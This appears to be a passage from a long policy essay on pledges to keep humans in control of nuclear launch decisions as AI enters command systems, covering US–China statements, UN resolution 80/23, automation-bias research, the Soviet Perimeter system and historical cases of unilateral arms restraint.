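The US State Department published the Political Declaration in February 2023 as a set of good practices that other governments could endorse. Its first version included the nuclear sentence as a best practice, but Shanahan notes that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. American policy did not change, since the posture review still stood, but the dozens of governments that later endorsed the declaration made no nuclear commitment by doing so. The sentence returned in September 2024 at the Seoul summit on responsible military AI. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear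 Nexus*, a SIPRI report by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), lists France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States among those that endorsed the Seoul text, but China did not endorse it.

Two months later in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Vaddi, a former White House senior director for arms control, says that Washington spent a couple of years seeking such a statement. He describes the result as much simpler and less expansive than the American sentence. He would not call it an agreement, but he considers getting the same sentence into both countries' readouts a win by the standards of US–China arms control. The Lima statement omits the words "informing" and "executing". A state could therefore automate the assessment of an attack, the choice of targets and the sending of the order, and still comply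 as long as a person made the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which Congress passed in December 2024, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These safeguards include the validation of communications from command authorities and the principle that executing a president's nuclear decision requires positive human actions. The policy guides the armed forces but does not ban any particular system.

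### The vote on resolution 80/23

Mexico proposed a broader text in 2025, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December as resolution 80/23. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight over NC3 systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines stating that such systems will not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves, and to tell relevant forums how they put this into practice, voluntarily and within the limits of national security. Despite the word "demands", Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

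The First Committee, which handles disarmament, had approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Reaching Critical Will, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). The full Assembly then adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The votes against came from Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states thus voted no. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-weapon state either abstained or voted against, which means China abstained, as did India and Pakistan if the term covers all nine nuclear-armed states.

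France, Britain and the United States thus rejected a resolution whose preamble quotes their promises. Their vote is poor evidence that they want machines to launch nuclear weapons, because the resolution covers much more than the launch decision. It applies to every system that carries a message or monitors a silo, and it calls for published doctrine on a subject these governments keep secret. It also opens by stating that the total elimination of nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use. In France's *Explanation of vote After the vote* (2025), a joint statement on that session's nuclear resolutions, the three governments shared the goal of a world without nuclear weapons but tied it to the NPT and to incremental progress.

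Washington also objected to UN oversight of military AI in general. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US delegation as complaining that a companion resolution, on military AI as a whole, might lead to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology". This objection is to the forum, so a government could hold it and still accept everything the nuclear text requires. Still, the three Western powers could have voted for human control in a resolution that called on them to explain how they apply it, and they declined.

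The 2026 NPT Review Conference might have given the principle wider standing. Before it met, the Stockholm Initiative, a group of states, submitted a paper on emerging technologies. Su and colleagues note that the paper highlighted the threat anti-satellite weapons pose to NC3. The conference failed to agree on a final document, so the treaty's members did not jointly commit to any of the wording on AI in its drafts.

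### Did Trump and Xi widen the promise?

On 20 November 2026, the day after President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. He said both sides also agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times reported his remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

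If accurate, this is much broader than Lima because it covers conventional war, but it requires less. A person who types in a request or watches a screen is "involved" without controlling anything. Bessent also did not say what makes an operation major.

Beijing has not publicly confirmed the military part. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which draws on the state news agency Xinhua, reports that at the meeting Xi asked both countries to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. Xi had used similar language at the White House in September, when the two governments agreed to hold an official AI dialogue. Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) reports that he called for human control over "AI technologies".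 A Chinese official could sincerely see Bessent's version as an example of that general principle, or deny that China ever agreed to it.

Frudd (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference, without the detail that Bessent gave. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) mentions no pledge on human control among the declaration's terms. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work. For now, the Lima sentence, which both governments published, is better evidence of what China accepts.

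### The other nuclear powers

Russia has made no comparable public pledge. Su and colleagues cite Western studies that find broad agreement among Russian experts on keeping humans central to nuclear use, and they judge that this fits near-term Russian military thinking. But expert opinion does not bind the Russian government, which voted against both the nuclear resolution and its companion.

India's debate is unofficial too. Retired officers have stressed human oversight and confidence-building measures, and at least one commentator has urged New Delhi to declare that AI will never launch its nuclear weapons autonomously. Pakistan has gone further by endorsing the Seoul text, although it may have the strongest practical reason to automate. After India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistani air bases in May 2025, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister claimed that his country had 30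 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues see this short window as a significant incentive for Pakistan to speed up its response with AI.

Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and it opposed resolution 80/23. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The law may refer to standing orders for human officers rather than to a machine, but no other nuclear-armed state has published anything like it.

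### In the loop, on the loop and meaningful control

The phrases in these texts come largely from debates over autonomous weapons. With a human *in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human *on the loop*, it acts unless a person stops it. A system with neither safeguard has the human *out of the loop*.

An officer in the loop must approve a launch before it happens, while a launch goes ahead unless an officer on the loop stops it. Suppose software recommends a launch in response to 100 false alarms, and the officer recognises 60 as false, wrongly accepts 10 and runs out of time on the other 30. There are 10 mistaken launches if the officer is in the loop and 40 if the officer is on the loop, because the 30 unanswered recommendations also go ahead. In a real attack, however, an officer in the loop who freezes blocks retaliation. A state that fears a surprise attack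 more than a false alarm therefore has a reason to prefer the on-the-loop arrangement, and the Lima wording does not clearly forbid it. Su and colleagues warn that states may equate "human control" with either arrangement.

*Meaningful human control* is an attempt to set a standard for what the person contributes, since someone who presses a button because a light has come on is also "in the loop". The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase in 2013 in arguments over autonomous weapons. There is no agreed definition, but proposals usually ask that the person understand the system and the situation, have time to judge, be able to stop the action, and answer for the result. Stanislav Petrov came fairly close to meeting that standard in 1983, since he had his own reasons to doubt the alarm and was free to report a malfunction.

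### The argument for the promise

Supporters of the promise rely on three claims:

1. Machines should not decide to use nuclear weapons.
2. A human in the chain of decision prevents that.
3. A public promise makes it more likely that the human will be there.

Most governments treat the first as obvious, but some serious people have built or proposed systems that strain it.

The Soviet Union put a system called **Perimeter** into service in 1985. The fullest public account is in the journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on accounts from former Soviet officers. In a crisis, the leadership could switch Perimeter on. Sensors would monitor for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and the system would check whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If explosions had occurred and the links had failed, authority would pass to a few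 duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners had considered a version without the officers and rejected it.

Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on Perimeter, argued that it made war less likely. A leader unsure whether a warning was real could activate the system and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if he died. Like sturdier communications, this would raise the threshold for striking first. The argument is a good one, but it depends on the people in the bunker and on sensors that respond only to actual explosions, which are much harder to mistake than a radar blip. Perimeter also offered little deterrence in the 1980s, because Moscow kept it secret.

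Whether Perimeter still has a human crew is uncertain. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it remained on duty. Former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the "Dead Hand" in an online quarrel with Trump in July 2025, and Trump announced the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. A half-automatic system can thus serve as a threat even if no one outside Russia knows how automatic it is.

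**An American dead hand.** In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two specialists who worked in US Air Force education, proposed an automated response for the United States. They argued that hypersonic and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and issue orders. They suggested the country might need an AI-based system that could do all three fast enough, with response decisions settled in advance. In a sense, humans would still make the decision when they wrote the system's rules.

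Perimeter waited for explosions, but a system built to respond within a missile's short flight time may have to act on a warning. In the worked example above, a warning system with a 0.1% false-alarm rate produced about 1,000 false alarms for every 99 real ones. A machine that launched on every alarm would start a nuclear war by mistake long before it answered a real attack. Engineers could require several independent sensors, but rules written in peacetime cannot anticipate every kind of error, and no officer would be present to notice that an attack made no sense. Submarines that can retaliate days later address the same fear without this danger. Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, said in 2019 that nuclear command was the one area where his enthusiasm for military AI stopped.

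People have caught every known false alarm so far, and no machine has a comparable record. Still, human judgment is not very reassuring. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, reasonably doubts that he would feel much better with a stressed president deciding in five minutes than with a computer.

### When the human sees only what the machine shows

The claim that a human in the chain prevents machine decisions is the weakest of the three. A leader's aides might hand over a one-page summary, compiled by a language model from hundreds of reports, that puts an attack at 90% likely and lists three options. If the leader chooses one, every promise in the table has arguably been kept, even though the model determined what the leader believed and which options were available.

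A person in that position can do little to filter out errors. If the leader sees only the alarm, the 1,000 false alarms and 99 real ones from the earlier example all look the same. Rejecting half of them at random avoids about 500 mistaken launches but also ignores about half of the real attacks, and the remaining alarms are just as likely to be false as before. To do better, the leader needs evidence that the machine lacks or has not used, such as a separate radar report, a call to the rival, or the thought that nobody would start a war with five missiles.

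Shanahan worries about a less visible version of this. Computer vision may pick out targets in a conventional war, and a language model may help staff frame a problem. Both can influence an assessment that later reaches the president, and leaders might not know that AI had shaped it. He proposes that US officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. When he wrote in September 2025, he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3, but that observation has dated quickly. In March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission of deterrence and response, according to Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, in its *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

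### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists have studied how readily people defer to machines, mostly in aviation. For *Automation Bias* (1998), Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a simulator and gave them a false automated message that an engine was on fire. No other instrument indicated a fire. Every pilot who received the message and responded to it shut the engine down, and about two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not appeared.

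A follow-up with 80 students, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), compared people monitoring a simulated flight with and without a computer aid. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice that reliable instruments contradicted, students followed the advice about 65% of the time.

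In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people rely on AI in a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants then received a suggestion from a supposed human analyst or AI system and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-trust it, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Harder tasks and lower self-confidence also affected how much people relied on help. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the study is better evidence of a general pattern than of how missile-warning crews would behave. If the pattern does carry over to those crews, an officer who has taken one short course on AI may be a worse check on an AI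 system than an officer who has taken none.

A newer medical trial is less encouraging about training. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed about 20 hours of AI training, to diagnose six cases with help from a language model, which they were free to ignore. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the model's advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors who received sound advice.

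There is at least one fatal example from combat. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as an enemy missile. The crew fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system.

This evidence may not apply to nuclear officers, who know that a mistake could kill millions. Some research finds that people become more wary of algorithms as the stakes rise, and American and Soviet crews did question the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983. But those crews had reason to distrust their equipment, and nobody has tested how officers would treat a system that had been right for ten years.

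### Six minutes

Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president might have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope. If explaining the alarm took two of those minutes and transmitting an order took one, the president would have three minutes to judge a warning that specialists had already endorsed and choose from a list of prepared options. He would plainly be in the loop, and his power to refuse would be worth a great deal, but he could not investigate the warning.

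Faster software might give a leader four minutes to decide instead of three, but the deadline exists because he fears an attack will destroy his missiles or his ability to command them. A promise that humans will decide does not remove that fear. A government could keep a human in charge of every nuclear decision and still have a launch-on-warning posture that makes the human's judgment nearly worthless.

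### Does a cheap promise change anything?

Critics object that leaders concede nothing by making the promise, because nobody wants automated launch. The Pentagon's puzzled reaction in 2021 supports this objection. A president gives up no power by promising to keep the launch decision, and Xi has no obvious wish to hand it to a computer.

Some people have seen a case for automating nuclear decisions. Lowther and McGiffin wanted the United States to consider an automated response, and ChinaTalk's summary of its interview includes the view that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command but America does not. An automated threat may also be useful to a leader who wants to frighten a rival. In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz ran survey experiments with British members of Parliament and the British public. In a scenario where Russia invades Estonia, nuclear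 threats tied to an automated launch system could seem more credible than threats that left humans in control. Schwartz and Horowitz call such a system extremely dangerous, but their result gives a reason why some future government might want one. A public promise to keep humans in control would make that choice harder to defend at home and abroad.

Vaddi makes the other reply, that the promise sets a baseline for harder questions. Once two governments have accepted that humans must control the decision, their officials can discuss what that requires, such as whether software may rank the options a president sees, how many independent sensors must agree before an alarm reaches national leaders, and whether an officer on the loop counts as human control. Su and colleagues recommend work of this kind, including talks on which features of an AI system rivals find destabilising, and the Arms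 Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

Little has been built on this baseline so far. The American wording of 2022 covered informing, deciding and executing, but to bring China in, Washington settled for a promise that covered only deciding. When the General Assembly tried to extend the principle to whole systems, no nuclear-weapon state voted for the resolution. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from an Indian think tank, attributes the resolution's limits to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with nuclear weapons and those without. No government has named a system that it cancelled or redesigned because of the promise.

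Shanahan raises a more serious worry than how easy the promise is to make. He welcomes the consensus but thinks it overshadows the less understood problem of AI creating false confidence in what leaders are told. A government that has promised never to let a machine launch may feel it has dealt with AI and nuclear weapons, when it has ruled out only the least likely danger. The promise is still worth having because it requires little of governments and rules out an option that a frightened state might one day find attractive. But it does no more than that until governments specify what the human must know and how much time the human must have to decide. Even then, to check compliance, an outsider would need to know how each country's armed forces use AI, which Vaddi describes as a well-kept secret.

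## Unilateral restraint: why a state would hold back first

A government gives up very little by promising to leave nuclear launch decisions to humans. Forgoing a capability that its armed forces want is harder to explain, especially when a rival remains free to build it. But governments have done so several times, for three reasons that are easy to confuse.

One reason for a state to hold back first is self-protection. Some capabilities, such as warning software that raises alarms its operators cannot explain, endanger the state that owns them. Removing such software makes the state safer whatever its rival does, even if the rival never knows. Former officials and security experts have made this case for "fail-safe" reviews, in which a nuclear-armed state searches its own systems for ways that an error, an intrusion or a false alarm could lead to a launch. According to the Euro-Atlantic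 Security Leadership Group's *Support for Space Security and Stability*, stronger safeguards of this kind would reduce nuclear risk without any negotiation, treaty or verification.

Another reason to hold back first is the hope that the rival will reciprocate, leaving both states better off. For that to happen, the rival has to notice the restraint and be willing to accept a similar limit.

The last reason is reassurance, in which a state gives something up to show that it does not intend to attack. This works only if the rival also believes that a state planning an attack would not have made the same sacrifice.

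Restraint reassures other states less when the state holding back has a good selfish reason to do so. A government that scraps a weapon because it mainly endangered its own crews gives up little, and an aggressive government might well do the same.

### Osgood's small steps

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, worked out the best-known plan for inviting reciprocity. He thought that distrust between Washington and Moscow distorted how each saw the other's proposals, and that visible action might succeed where negotiation had stalled. He called the plan graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT:

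1. The state publicly announces a small conciliatory step before taking it, and explains that the step is part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension.
2. It carries out the step and invites the rival to respond in some form.
3. If the rival makes a comparable gesture, the state takes a bigger step, and the exchange continues.
4. If the rival does nothing, the state keeps offering small steps for a considerable time, even when tension rises elsewhere.
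5. If the plan fails, the state can reverse its steps without serious harm to its security.

Choosing the steps is difficult because each must be small enough that a betrayal would not be dangerous, yet clear enough that the adversary cannot dismiss it, as nuclear-policy specialist Matthew Bunn explains in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013). *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), a student newspaper's account of Osgood's ideas, gives early examples such as withdrawing from some foreign bases and making the American early-warning system work in both directions, presumably so that it could also show Moscow that no American attack was coming. Schelling reasoned similarly when he suggested that a state might pay to improve its rival's alert system.

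Supporters of GRIT usually cite June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. Within two months, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Bunn also credits the approach with reciprocal cuts to defence budgets, the production of nuclear material for weapons and troops in Central Europe.

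Bunn writes that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book, though the archival evidence is thinner than that suggests. Sarah Bidgood, a nonproliferation specialist who also considers Kennedy's approach an example of GRIT, cites two entries for the book in his papers, one of them for a copy sent by a correspondent in Michigan. Kennedy also gave up fairly little with his pledge, because the United States had completed a large series of atmospheric tests the year before. The Cuban missile crisis had given both leaders a strong reason to want an agreement, whoever moved first.

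Bidgood notes the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler's objection that returning several small favours does not show how a rival will behave when more is at stake, and that the temptation to exploit the other side grows with each round. Osgood's later work put much more emphasis on protecting the state that moves first, but this requires keeping the early steps modest, and modest steps reveal less about the rival.

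### What a promise has to cost

Andrew Kydd (2000) found in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy states can reassure each other with gestures if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation.

Suppose a rival thinks a state is equally likely to be peaceful or aggressive. Either kind of state gains 10 if it is trusted and loses 1 by making a promise. Both would give up 1 for a chance at 10, so both make the promise, and the rival still thinks the state is 50% likely to be peaceful.

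A different promise requires a peaceful state to give up 5 and an aggressive one to give up 15, because the aggressive state was counting on the capability for an attack. The peaceful state still gains 5 overall, but the aggressive state would lose 5 overall, so it doesn't make the promise. If the rival sees a state make and keep the promise, it can become 100% confident that the state is peaceful.

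In general, if a peaceful state makes the promise with probability a and an aggressive one with probability b, Bayes' rule gives

P(peaceful | promise) = 0.5a / (0.5a + 0.5b).

The result depends more on the difference between what the two kinds of state would lose by making the promise than on the size of the loss. Both would make it if each lost 5, and neither would if each lost 15.

A pledge that AI will never launch nuclear weapons by itself is weak evidence of peaceful intent, since a state planning a surprise attack can still order it in the usual way. Forgoing software that tracks a rival's mobile missiles would be stronger evidence, because a state planning to disarm its rival needs such software more than one that only wants to deter an attack. Refusing to make even an easy pledge can be informative, since the state would give up little by making it.

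The costly promise also depends on the rival being able to see whether the state has kept it. An aggressive state that cheats in secret avoids the cost of 15. Suppose it pays 1 for the announcement, keeps the capability and gains 10 unless the rival catches it, in which case it gains nothing. If the chance of detection is d, the expected value of cheating is

(1 − d) × 10 − 1.

This is positive whenever the chance of detection is below 90%. If the rival has a 50% chance of catching a cheat and finds none, its belief that the state is peaceful rises only from 50% to 67%. If detection is impossible, its belief stays at 50%. A peaceful state that keeps the promise then loses 5 without gaining any trust, so it may decide not to keep it.

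Restraint in software is hard to verify, because a state could delete a targeting program in front of witnesses and keep a copy. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms-control inspectors usually rely on physical measurements, for which AI systems have no good equivalent.

### Does reassurance work on people?

Offensive realists, who argue that states must assume the worst about one another, doubt that a suitable promise exists. They argue that a frightened peaceful state will not dare make a promise risky enough to be convincing, and that an aggressive state will also make any promise safe enough for a peaceful one. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this "Goldilocks problem" with a game-theoretic model based on Kydd's theory.

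Two players each choose whether to cooperate, see the result and then choose again. In the illustrative version, a peaceful player scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 for exploiting a partner who cooperates. For an aggressive player, those two scores are swapped. Either type scores 0 if neither player cooperates and −1 if its partner exploits it. Multiplying the first round's scores by a weight can make that round more or less important than the second.

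In a two-round game where each player thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is peaceful, the first round can reveal whether a player is peaceful or aggressive. Peaceful players are assumed to cooperate in the first round and then trust only partners who did the same. When the two rounds matter equally, an aggressive player can expect 0.67 from exploiting its partner immediately and only 0.33 from building trust first, so it exploits immediately and reveals itself. When the first round is worth half as much, immediate exploitation yields 0.33 and waiting yields 0.5. The aggressive player then cooperates in order to betray its partner later, so first-round cooperation is little evidence that a player is peaceful.

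If the first round is worth three times as much as the second, even a peaceful player does better by refusing to cooperate. With these scores, the first round separates peaceful from aggressive players when it is worth between two-thirds and two times as much as the second. Kydd argues that such a range always exists, however little the two sides trust each other at the start.

The experiment involved 321 participants, almost all of them undergraduates, playing for small sums of money. Each player knew their own type but knew only the odds that their partner was peaceful. As Kydd's theory predicts, cooperation revealed more about a player's type when it was riskier. Peaceful players accounted for less than 60% of cooperative moves when the first-round stakes were lowest, compared with nearly 85% when they were highest. Two peaceful players were most likely to cooperate in the second round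 when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

However, the players cooperated much less often than the theory predicts. When the chance of a peaceful partner was one in three, two peaceful players still ended up in conflict 60% to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Undergraduates playing for small sums may behave differently from heads of government with cities at risk. But the players knew the rules, the odds and exactly what their partner had done. Nuclear rivals usually know much less, so reassurance is probably harder outside the laboratory.

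### Halting nuclear tests

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced it would stop nuclear testing. It had just finished a series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one. The Soviets resumed testing in September, and Moscow radio said American behaviour had forced the decision. TIME's *The Atom* reported that students of Soviet diplomacy increasingly suspected Moscow had never intended a permanent halt.

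President Eisenhower had meanwhile offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October while the two sides negotiated a ban. By early November, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing. TIME noted that the American halt rested mainly on good faith, with no provision for inspection. Other countries could detect fallout from explosions in the atmosphere, but small underground tests were much harder to identify. So each side could be fairly confident that the other had stopped large atmospheric tests, but could not tell whether it was preparing to resume testing.

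The Soviet Union had been preparing to resume nuclear testing, and on 1 September 1961, with test-ban talks still under way, it began a series of 45 tests in 65 days, including the largest bomb any country has ever exploded. Moscow blamed NATO's policies. The United States had dismantled most of its test facilities in Nevada and the Pacific and found it difficult and expensive to resume, according to the foreword to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985). Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023) reports that the resulting burst of testing in 1961 and 1962 accounted for 77% of the total explosive yield of more than 460 tests.

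Calling this a broken promise slightly oversimplifies it, because Eisenhower had declared in December 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing. France, a U.S. ally that had never joined the halt, tested its first bomb two months later. Mutual restraint had also lasted almost three years without a treaty, but many American officials remembered the moratorium as a Soviet trick.

That memory was still strong in 1985, when Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet tests from 6 August and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration refused. Its officials argued that the Soviet Union had just completed a busy series of tests, and that the United States could not adequately verify a halt and needed to keep testing its own weapons. John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, cited 1961 in his foreword to Ogle's history that September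 as proof that the Soviets could prepare for tests in secret. He quoted Kennedy's warning that if the Soviets fooled the Americans twice, it would be the Americans' fault.

Gorbachev extended the halt several times. It had been a small sacrifice at first, because it began just after a series of tests, but the sacrifice grew as Soviet weapon designers fell behind schedule. In 1986 he also allowed American scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group, to install seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. By Kydd's reasoning, the greater sacrifice and easier verification should have made the halt more convincing. The United States nevertheless carried out more than 20 tests during the moratorium, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

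Reassurance probably could not have changed the result, because the Reagan administration had reasons to test that did not depend on Gorbachev's intentions. His restraint had more influence on Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to suspend funding for most tests if the Soviet Union also refrained from testing, although it dropped the measure before the Reykjavik summit that October.

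### The cuts of 1991–92

The most successful case involved tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons intended for use on or near a battlefield. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched tactical weapons, remove nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and cut its stock of nuclear gravity bombs by about two-thirds. Gorbachev announced largely matching steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, reaffirmed them after the Soviet Union collapsed.

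Gorbachev added a one-year halt to nuclear testing and a cut of 700,000 people in the armed forces, according to the papers of his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev. The National Security Archive's *Unilateral US Nuclear Pullback 1991 Matched* (2016) reports that Bush's package took up ideas Gorbachev had proposed years earlier, which gave Bush some reason to expect a good response.

The strongest motive was fear of losing control of the weapons. After a failed coup in August 1991, Soviet republics were breaking away, some with nuclear warheads still on their territory. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, report that a coalition of opposition groups in Azerbaijan had already tried to seize some of the warheads. Moscow wanted the weapons back, and Washington wanted that to happen quickly. Both governments also hoped to save money, and the United States had less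 need for nuclear weapons overseas. *Following START*, an article in Foreign Policy Analysis, argues that the United States took significant risks by moving first. Success was indeed not assured, but leaving the Soviet weapons scattered was also risky.

The two sides could check very little, because the announcements gave percentages without baseline numbers and the initiatives had no verification procedures. In a November 1991 assessment, available from the Center for History and New Media, the CIA estimated that Gorbachev's measures would destroy almost 75% of Soviet tactical warheads but doubted that he could carry them out.

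The two sides soon disagreed about weapons they had agreed to put in "central storage". Sokov and Potter explain that Washington took this to mean storage far from the bases where ships and missiles operated, while Moscow meant sites run by a particular department of its defence ministry, some of which were at naval bases. A Russian general said in 2007 that his country could put the weapons back on ships if necessary.

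Implementation was also slow. The United States finished in 2003, five years late. In 2004 Russia said it had reduced its tactical arsenal by 75%, but six months later it declared it was not bound by the initiatives, which it called a gesture of goodwill. Russia continued its reductions anyway, and in 2018 its foreign ministry said the initiatives remained "fully relevant". Sokov and Potter estimate that the two countries together removed at least 25,000 tactical weapons from service, a deeper reduction than any treaty had achieved.

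Self-protection explains these reductions better than reassurance does, because neither side could check whether the other was keeping its word. Each government had its own reasons to remove and dismantle the weapons, and each benefited from the other's cuts even without knowing exactly how large they were. Attempts to repeat the method when those reasons were weaker had less success. In 2001 President George W. Bush proposed large reductions without a formal agreement, but Vladimir Putin wanted a treaty, and they signed a very short one. In 2013 Moscow would not accept President Obama's idea of a joint declaration on further cuts unless it also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons.

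### Biological weapons and anti-satellite tests

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, limited American research to defence and ordered existing stocks destroyed. He had strong practical reasons. Military planners doubted the weapons would be reliable, American nuclear weapons already deterred biological attack, and continued research might help poorer countries develop a cheap way to kill very large numbers of people.

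Some of this restraint was visible. The army destroyed its stocks, and part of Fort Detrick, the centre of the American programme, became a cancer research laboratory. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the weapons but provided no system of inspection. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no leader in Moscow officially acknowledged the programme until Yeltsin did in 1992.

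Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and had assumed the Americans were hiding their work more carefully. The United States had given up a real capability, but Soviet officials could explain away what they saw, and their own government could cheat because the treaty had no inspections.

The American pledge against destructive anti-satellite missile tests, which Vice-President Kamala Harris announced in April 2022, was much easier to check. Radar operators in several countries can detect the debris from such a test, so a state would struggle to hide a breach. Five months before the pledge, Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris and forcing astronauts on the International Space Station to take shelter.

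The pledge also required the United States to give up little. The country depends heavily on satellites and has much to lose from debris. It had not conducted a destructive test since 2008, when it showed that a missile-defence interceptor could hit a satellite, and it kept its interceptors. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to support the idea. Of the three other countries that had destroyed a satellite with a missile, Russia and China voted against and India abstained. By the end of 2023 more than 35 states, including Britain and France, had made commitments similar to the American one.

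Russian and Chinese diplomats objected that the pledge did not restrict the possession of anti-satellite weapons or other ways of attacking satellites. They preferred a treaty on weapons in space. The criticism is fair, but a ban on tests can still prevent debris without settling the rest of the dispute.

No country carried out such a test in the three years after the American announcement, but there had been only four in the previous 15 years. At that average rate, a three-year gap would occur by chance about 45% of the time, so the quiet period is weak evidence that the pledge changed anyone's behaviour.

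### Exploitation and the other objections

Critics of unilateral restraint often argue first that it gives up an advantage. According to the National Security Archive, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials made this argument to Eisenhower, believing that continued nuclear testing was necessary to preserve American superiority. TIME reported that after the testing moratorium began, the Defense Department and the commission complained that the moratorium was holding back work on compact weapons with less fallout. Eisenhower extended it anyway. The difficult return to testing in 1961 showed that the critics had a point, because skilled teams disperse and equipment disappears when testing stops.

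A state that holds back first can limit the risk of falling behind by staying ready to start again. When the United States accepted the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests, it adopted a policy of remaining ready to resume them. A state could likewise stop deploying a military AI system while continuing defensive research. But a rival may see this readiness as preparation to cheat, and a state that can easily reverse its restraint gives up less and so reassures its rival less. Pausing AI may at least set a state back less than it appears. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that armed forces absorb AI much more slowly than companies develop it, so a pause on a new model would not necessarily delay military capability by the same amount of time.

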